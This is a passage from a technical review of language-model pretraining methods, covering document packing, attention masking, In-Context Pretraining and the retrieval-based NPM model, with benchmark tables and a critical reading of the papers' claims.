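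The gain depended on combining the articles differently in each pass through the data. When the same articles stayed together in the same order, accuracy fell to 57.0%, lower than when training on single articles. Packing ten articles also made the model much worse at recalling the content of each one. The setting favours packing because the benchmark specifies which articles belong together, whereas In-Context Pretraining can only estimate this from similarity.

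### How current models pack documents

Masking between packed texts predates both methods. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) used it for BERT, an early masked model, and notes that GPT-3 went without it to save computation. That is now a weaker reason to skip masking, since Zhao and colleagues' masking slowed training by 4% with a recent attention implementation, compared with 32% and 52% with two others.

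In-Context Pretraining is hard to combine with masking that blocks attention between documents. With such a mask, the choice of which documents share a window affects only the mix of text in a batch, so developers who mask all documents lose the intended benefit of ordering them.

*FlashCP* (2026), a paper on training with long windows, describes packing with masking as widely adopted. Meta used a mask for Llama 3, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it had limited impact in standard pretraining and became important only in continued training on very long sequences. Zhao and colleagues' gains may therefore not carry over to much larger models. In tests for *KORMo* (2025), an open Korean and English model, masking raised average benchmark accuracy from 43.4% to 44.5%, and the developers adopted it. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describe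 masks at document boundaries.

The practice is not universal. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in its 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, describes packing documents without a mask between them.

Some developers have focused on where documents get cut. Standard packing splits many documents, so a window can begin partway through a text, without its opening. Best-fit packing, from *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), looks for a window with enough room for each whole document. In that paper's experiments, adding a mask to standard packing improved perplexity from 9.64 to 9.53 but made summaries slightly worse. Best-fit packing gave the best results on practical tasks.

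Alibaba's Qwen team chose best-fit packing for a coding model with 80 billion parameters. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) explains that records of a model using software tools usually define the tools only at the beginning, so cutting a record can leave the model with tool calls but no definitions. Ordinary packing split 30% of the documents. In a test on real software bugs, best-fit packing, with very long documents divided in advance, reduced the share of empty answers from 39% to 25% and raised the average similarity between predicted and correct fixes from 16.7% to 20.2%.

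### Long sequences from related text

The same Qwen model's developers also joined files from the same code repository in windows of up to 262,144 tokens. They trained on about 600 billion tokens of this data and found it more useful than separate files alone. Shi and colleagues had suggested joining whole repositories as future work. This needs no similarity search because the files are already grouped by repository.

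A model can also generate documents whose relations are known. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each web document up to 32 times. Inspired by In-Context Pretraining, they joined all the versions of a document instead of shuffling them. By their estimate, a 300-million-parameter model trained on shuffled rewrites performed as well as one trained on 1.48 times as much real text, and joining the rewrites raised this to 1.64 times. The gain was larger on long scientific papers. The team trained all its models without a mask, so the models could use one version of a document to predict the next.

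Similarity alone doesn't show that one document helps to predict another. A method called EntropyLong tests this directly, by measuring how much a candidate document B reduces a model's uncertainty about a difficult token x in document A:

ΔH = [H(x | earlier text in A) − H(x | B, earlier text in A)] / H(x | earlier text in A)

H is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. If adding B lowers H from 5 to 3, ΔH is 0.4. EntropyLong keeps only documents whose ΔH exceeds a threshold and places them before A.

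*PolicyLong* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeats this selection as training goes on, because tokens that were difficult at first become easy. It also adds documents that resemble the useful ones but have not passed the test, so that the model has to find the right evidence among distractions. Before any of this training, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.2 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts. It scored 66.0 with PolicyLong, 63.5 with EntropyLong, and 61.7 with NExtLong, which chooses distracting documents by their similarity.

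Naturally long documents may be better training data than any arrangement of short ones. In *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026), Jia, Zhou and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on 6 billion tokens, either from randomly chosen long documents or from documents packed into windows of 128,000 tokens. The two versions did about equally well on short inputs, but at full length the one trained on long documents scored 3.3 points higher on RULER and 2.5 higher on HELMET, a broader set of long-text tasks. The packing did not group documents by similarity, so the comparison doesn't show whether related documents would have closed the gap. Selecting long documents in which distant text makes many tokens easier to predict raised the average RULER score by another 3.3 points and the HELMET average by another 4.5.

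## What the tests show about facts, rare words and long contexts

### Rare names and rare facts

If retrieval avoids the softmax's trouble with long, unusual names, NPM should have its biggest advantage on the names that are hardest for other models to produce. Min and colleagues tested this on fill-in-the-blank facts, trivia questions and translated names. They gave the models no worked examples and scored them by exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer. BM25 first selected three passages from an August 2019 copy of English Wikipedia, and NPM searched those. The other models answered from their weights alone or with up to five BM25 passages in their input.

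T-REx and Google-RE test models on single facts, such as where a person died. KAMEL covers a wider range of facts in question form. T5 is a Google model that processes its input with one network and generates text with another.

| Model | Size relative to NPM | T-REx | Google-RE | KAMEL | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPM | 1 | 34.5 | 27.9 | 15.6 | 32.2 | 10.8 |
| T5 3B with BM25 | 8.5 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 16.2 | 39.6 | 10.8 |
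| OPT 13B with BM25 | 37 | 18.9 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 34.0 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3 13B with BM25 | 37 | 22.2 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 32.4 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3 175B | 500 | 25.7 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 49.0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3 175B with BM25 | 500 | 32.0 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 44.9 | 6.4 |

NPM led clearly on Google-RE and narrowly on T-REx. On the other three datasets, Min and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that NPM consistently outperforms models 37 times its size, with or without BM25. On TriviaQA, both 13-billion-parameter models and the much smaller T5 3B did better than NPM when they had BM25 passages, and GPT-3 175B did far better without retrieval. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 13B with BM25 was slightly ahead of NPM.

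The lead on T-REx also depends on the choice of questions. Some questions make the answer easy to guess, such as one asking which company makes the Apple Watch. On the T-REx questions without such hints, NPM scored 29.0, behind GPT-3 175B with BM25 at 31.6. On the Google-RE questions without hints, NPM kept its lead, scoring 23.0 against 16.6 for the best competitor.

BM25 matters even more. When NPM searched all of Wikipedia with its own vectors instead, its T-REx score fell from 34.5 to 16.1, well below GPT-3 175B without retrieval. Min and colleagues suggest this is because word matching and vector search find different things, and because NPM can compare every token exactly, not approximately, when BM25 narrows the search to three passages. About half of NPM's score on these facts depends on a conventional search engine finding the right page first. Finding it is easier here than in general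 because the questions name the person or thing they are about.

Another weakness of the comparison with GPT-3 is that GPT-3 175B was bad at using retrieved passages without examples to follow. Adding passages found with BM25 lowered its scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Outperforming GPT-3 with BM25 is therefore weaker evidence than outperforming a model trained to read retrieved text would be.

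The evidence on rare names comes from grouping answers by how many tokens the tokenizer splits them into. On T-REx and Google-RE, NPM's lead over GPT-3 grew with the number of tokens. On TempLAMA, a set of facts that change over time, T5 with BM25 kept up with NPM on single-token names but fell behind on multi-token names. The TempLAMA result is stronger evidence because T5 could also draw on Wikipedia and still had more trouble producing the names.

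But the number of tokens in a name measures how unusual its spelling is, which is only loosely related to how obscure a fact is. *Thessaloniki* has four tokens, yet it is the second-largest city in Greece. Long names are also harder to produce, even for a model that has learned the answer. The results are therefore good evidence that NPM is better at producing rare words, but weaker evidence that it is better at rare facts. Counting the documents that mention a fact, as Kandpal and colleagues did, would have tested the claim about rare facts more directly. The scoring method for T-REx and Google-RE also favours NPM somewhat. Because the original data lean toward common names, the team averaged accuracy over groups of short and long answers, which gives long names extra weight.

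### Names in other scripts

NPM was trained only on English text, but it averaged 52.4 when translating names from English into 15 other languages. The next-best English-only model, OPT 13B, averaged 24.6 with BM25 retrieval and 1.0 without it. A multilingual version of T5, 11 times the size of NPM, averaged 56.6 with BM25 and 4.1 without it.

Min and colleagues built the translation test from the first paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles, which often give a name in its original language. They paired that name with the article's title. English Wikipedia is also NPM's reference corpus, so the answer to "The Korean translation of Banpo Bridge is" appears in the corpus, close to the words "Banpo Bridge". NPM only has to find the answer and copy it, and did not learn to translate.

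Ordinary models often fail to copy an answer even when it is in the passage they are given. In a further test where the passage was guaranteed to contain the answer, OPT 13B gave the right name 33.0% of the time and NPM 65.4%. NPM's advantage came from scripts that an English tokenizer breaks into many fragments. In Greek, it scored 60.9 in the main test, against 24.9 for OPT 13B with BM25. In Czech and Polish, which use the Latin alphabet, NPM scored about 33, while OPT 6.7B with BM25 scored 54.1 and 47.5. Perhaps a Greek or Korean name is easier to pick out because it looks different from the English around it.

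This supports the narrow claim that NPM can output words that almost never appeared in its encoder's training data. A translator would also need to translate names that have no translation in the corpus, which NPM cannot do.

### Replacing outdated facts

To test whether a newer corpus updates NPM's answers, Min and colleagues collected facts that had changed or appeared between the 2019 and 2022 versions of Wikipedia, along with facts that had stayed the same. They kept only facts whose answer appears on the subject's own Wikipedia page.

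NPM answered 2.9% of the questions about changed facts correctly with the 2019 Wikipedia and 17.5% with the 2022 version, without further training. Its score on unchanged facts rose only slightly, from 18.9% to 19.5%. OPT 13B without retrieval scored 2.1% on the changed facts, and its operators would have to retrain it to improve that score.

Retrieve-and-generate models can also be updated this way. T5 with BM25, about twice the size of NPM, went from 3.0 to 20.1 on changed facts, a larger improvement than NPM's. NPM did better on unchanged facts and slightly better on the average of the two sets (18.5 against 17.5). The ability to update comes from looking things up, and NPM's way of doing so has no clear advantage. It also takes more computation, since the encoder has to compute new vectors for the new text, while BM25 only needs a new word index. Even with the right edition of Wikipedia,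 NPM got more than four in five of these questions wrong.

### Sourced, faithful and true answers

People who want a model "grounded" in text may want its answers to have any of three properties, each of which can occur without the others. An answer is sourced if a reader can find the text it came from, faithful if it agrees with the text the model was given, and true if it agrees with the world.

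Every phrase NPM can return exists somewhere in the corpus, so every answer has a source, but that source may not support the answer. NPM scores a phrase by how well its surroundings match the blank, and a passage can match well without stating the fact. In the paper's illustration, NPM completes "Hagios Demetrios is located in" with *Thessaloniki*, taken from the words "the patron saint of Thessaloniki". The answer is correct, but those words give the city of which Demetrius is patron, not the location of the church, so a reader would have to confirm the answer elsewhere on the page. Min and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, but not whether the retrieved passages supported them.

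A source can also be wrong or out of date. When NPM used the 2019 Wikipedia to answer questions about 2022, it could copy correctly from the right article and still give a false answer. NPM has no separate step for judging whether a passage is reliable, and each page that repeats a mistake adds to that mistake's score.

Models that answer from their weights have the opposite problem, since they can answer without a source. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), when the models did not know the answer to a factual question, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time and GPT-6.2 Sol guessed 55% of the time.

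In-Context Pretraining is meant to teach a model to use earlier text faithfully. Shi and colleagues tested this on two datasets in which the input contradicts what a model has probably learned. NQ-Swap replaces the real answer in a passage with a different name and counts the replacement as correct. MemoTrap asks for an unfamiliar ending to a familiar phrase.

| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|
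| Random packing | 39.6 | 48.4 |
| kNN packing | 42.1 | 54.3 |
| ICLM | 45.8 | 56.2 |

ICLM followed the input more often than the other models. Little of this gain can be explained by ICLM remembering less and so having less to override, because it did about as well as the randomly packed model on closed-book questions (17.0 for both on Natural Questions, and 48.0 against 49.3 on TriviaQA). Weaker memory may account for part of the gain from kNN packing, since the kNN-packed model was much worse at those questions.

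On NQ-Swap, a model scores higher by repeating false information from the passage it is given. Relying on the passage is right when it is a newer and better source than the model's memory, but not when it is mistaken or someone has planted it to mislead. The test therefore doesn't measure whether ICLM is more truthful, although the paper reports it under the heading "Factuality".

Questions with real passages are a better test of whether greater use of context produces correct answers. Shi and colleagues gave each model the top ten passages from Wikipedia. On TriviaQA, the passages lowered the randomly packed model's score from 49.3 to 48.1, perhaps because unhelpful passages distracted it, and raised ICLM's from 48.0 to 51.6. On Natural Questions, both models started at 17.0 without passages and improved with them, the randomly packed model to 28.5 and ICLM to 32.2. The reference answers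 in these tests are meant to be true, so ICLM's greater use of the passages did produce more correct answers. However, ICLM's best TriviaQA score, 51.6 with passages, is only modestly higher than the other model's best, 49.3 without them.

### Reading and long documents

The abstract of the In-Context Pretraining paper lists improvements of 5% to 16%, measured relative to the original score. For example, a rise from 32.5 to 34.1 is 1.6 points, or 5%. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter models, averaged over the datasets for each ability.

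| Ability | Headline gain | Random packing | ICLM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples | 8% | 66.0 | 71.3 | 5.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 15% | 37.6 | 43.2 | 5.6 |
| Following the given text | 16% | 44.0 | 51.0 | 7.0 |
| Answering with retrieved passages | 9% | 38.3 | 41.9 | 3.6 |
| Long-context reasoning | 5% | 32.5 | 34.1 | 1.6 |

In the reading tests, each model answered questions about a text after two worked examples. ICLM did better on all six datasets, but the gains were uneven. It gained 2.0 points on RACE-High, a set of English exams for Chinese high schools, and 8.5 on DROP, which involves counting and arithmetic over a paragraph. On HotpotQA, the score rose 11.4 points, from 10.5 to 21.9, which accounts for a third of the average improvement.

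Shi and colleagues' explanation predicts the large gain on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on multiple documents. The kNN packing results also support it, since that model did worse than random packing on the other five reading datasets but better on HotpotQA (14.4 against 10.5). Seeing related documents together seems to have helped with this kind of question even though the repeated documents hurt results on the other datasets. The lack of a masked baseline is still the main objection, but it is weaker here because related packing beat masking on HotpotQA in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

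The evidence on long documents is more limited. It comes from SCROLLS, a benchmark that includes questions about stories and research papers, inferences about contracts, and summaries of meetings and government reports. The team fine-tuned each model on a task's training data before testing it. ICLM scored highest on all five datasets, by 0.6 to 2.5 points.

Shi and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reduces the benefit. If so, that would matter in practice, because developers fine-tune nearly every model they release to the public. But SCROLLS also has longer texts than the reading tests, so the small gain may have another cause. Training on joined documents of about 1,300 tokens each may improve a model's reading of one long document less than its reading of several short ones. Testing the same fine-tuned models on HotpotQA would have helped to separate the two explanations.

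### Reasoning with retrieved tokens

Answering a question that depends on several facts takes more than finding a fact. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, examined this for kNN-LM, the method closest to NPM. They added datastores to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks.

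Each datastore lowered perplexity on the kind of text it contained, and retrieval helped a little with classifying sentiment and topics. It lowered scores on most reasoning tasks, usually by a small amount. With the Wikipedia datastore, Llama 3 8B fell from 25.1 to 24.5 on HotpotQA and from 45.7 to 44.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers tuned the weight of the datastore on examples from HotpotQA and OpenbookQA, the best weight was close to zero.

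To test whether poor retrieval caused the errors, Geng and colleagues built datastores from the test questions and answers, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Llama 3's HotpotQA score rose from 25.1 to 49.9, and its perplexity on the answers fell from 158 to 8. On OpenbookQA, its score rose from 55.8 to 95.6. Geng and colleagues conclude that kNN-LMs fail at reasoning even with perfect retrieval, and the model did still miss about half the available credit on HotpotQA. But the gains on both tests show that better retrieval would help a great deal, even though it would not fix every error.

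Some examples suggest how the datastore can lead to wrong answers. One question was which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared as a guest in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. Llama alone correctly answered Don S. Davis. With the datastore, it answered Michael Shanks, because the nearest stored contexts were all about the cast of *Stargate SG-1* and matched only half of the question. The system also chose Asda over Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK after finding the phrase "Supermarket giant Asda". It tended to choose names that are common in the datastore, such as the B-25 bomber when the answer was the B-17.

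Some of this should also apply to NPM. It too chooses words by the similarity of their contexts, and it adds up occurrences, which favours common names. It could not count a list of musical instruments, another task on which kNN-LM failed, unless the right number appeared in a suitable context. But NPM is trained to learn which contexts should match, while kNN-LM reuses vectors from a model trained for something else. NPM also reads both sides of the blank and doesn't have to combine its search results with a second set of predictions.

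The type of question also matters. An actor named in articles about both programmes could score points from each, so adding the scores might help NPM with the *Stargate SG-1* question. It would not help with another of Geng and colleagues' examples, which asks for the two rivers that meet at the town where Copsi, an earl of Northumbria, went to live. The system has to identify the town before it can look for the rivers, and NPM makes only one search per blank. None of NPM's tests was designed to measure this kind of reasoning, so this limit is an inference from how NPM works.

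### Reasoning from remembered documents

In-Context Pretraining might help with such questions in a different way, by linking related facts in the model's weights. The packing study by Prato and colleagues is relevant here because its models answered multi-article questions from memory. The study used HotpotQA and a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA. For each question, these benchmarks list the articles that contain the answer and others that are only on a similar topic. The articles in each window came from the same list.

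Each model had to write out the titles and contents of the articles it needed before giving an answer. This let the team measure separately whether the model chose the right articles, whether it remembered them correctly and whether it answered correctly. The results for Llama 3.2 3B on HotpotQA were:

| Articles per window | Correct titles | Wrong contents under a correct title | Correct answers |
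|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.2% | 31.2% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 69.9% | 14.2% | 64.9% |
| 6 | 71.9% | 24.9% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 44.5% | 62.6% |

The model was best at identifying which articles it needed with six articles per window, but best at remembering their contents with two. Prato and colleagues suggest that in larger groups the contents of different articles become entangled in the model's memory. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, using six articles per window raised accuracy from 62.3% to 79.2%. The larger Llama 3.1 8B also improved on HotpotQA, from 64.3% to 72.3% with two articles per window.

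Packing more articles into each window required more training. Gemma 2 2B's training loss levelled off after 1.6 million documents, counting repeats, with one article per window, 2.8 million with four and 5.5 million with eight. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training. Packing still helped when the number of articles per batch was the same, so larger batches do not explain the improvement.

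These results do not confirm ICLM's gain on HotpotQA, because Shi and colleagues gave their model the relevant text to read, while Prato and colleagues tested memory. On closed-book questions, which also test memory, ICLM did no better than random packing. Repetition may explain the difference. In-Context Pretraining uses every document once, in one window, whereas Prato and colleagues trained their models on each article many times, grouped with different articles. The benefit disappeared when the groups and their order stayed fixed, and shuffling the order within fixed groups recovered about half of it. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in early experiments with related news articles, where letting documents attend to each other helped a great deal, but only when the model was trained on the data more than once.
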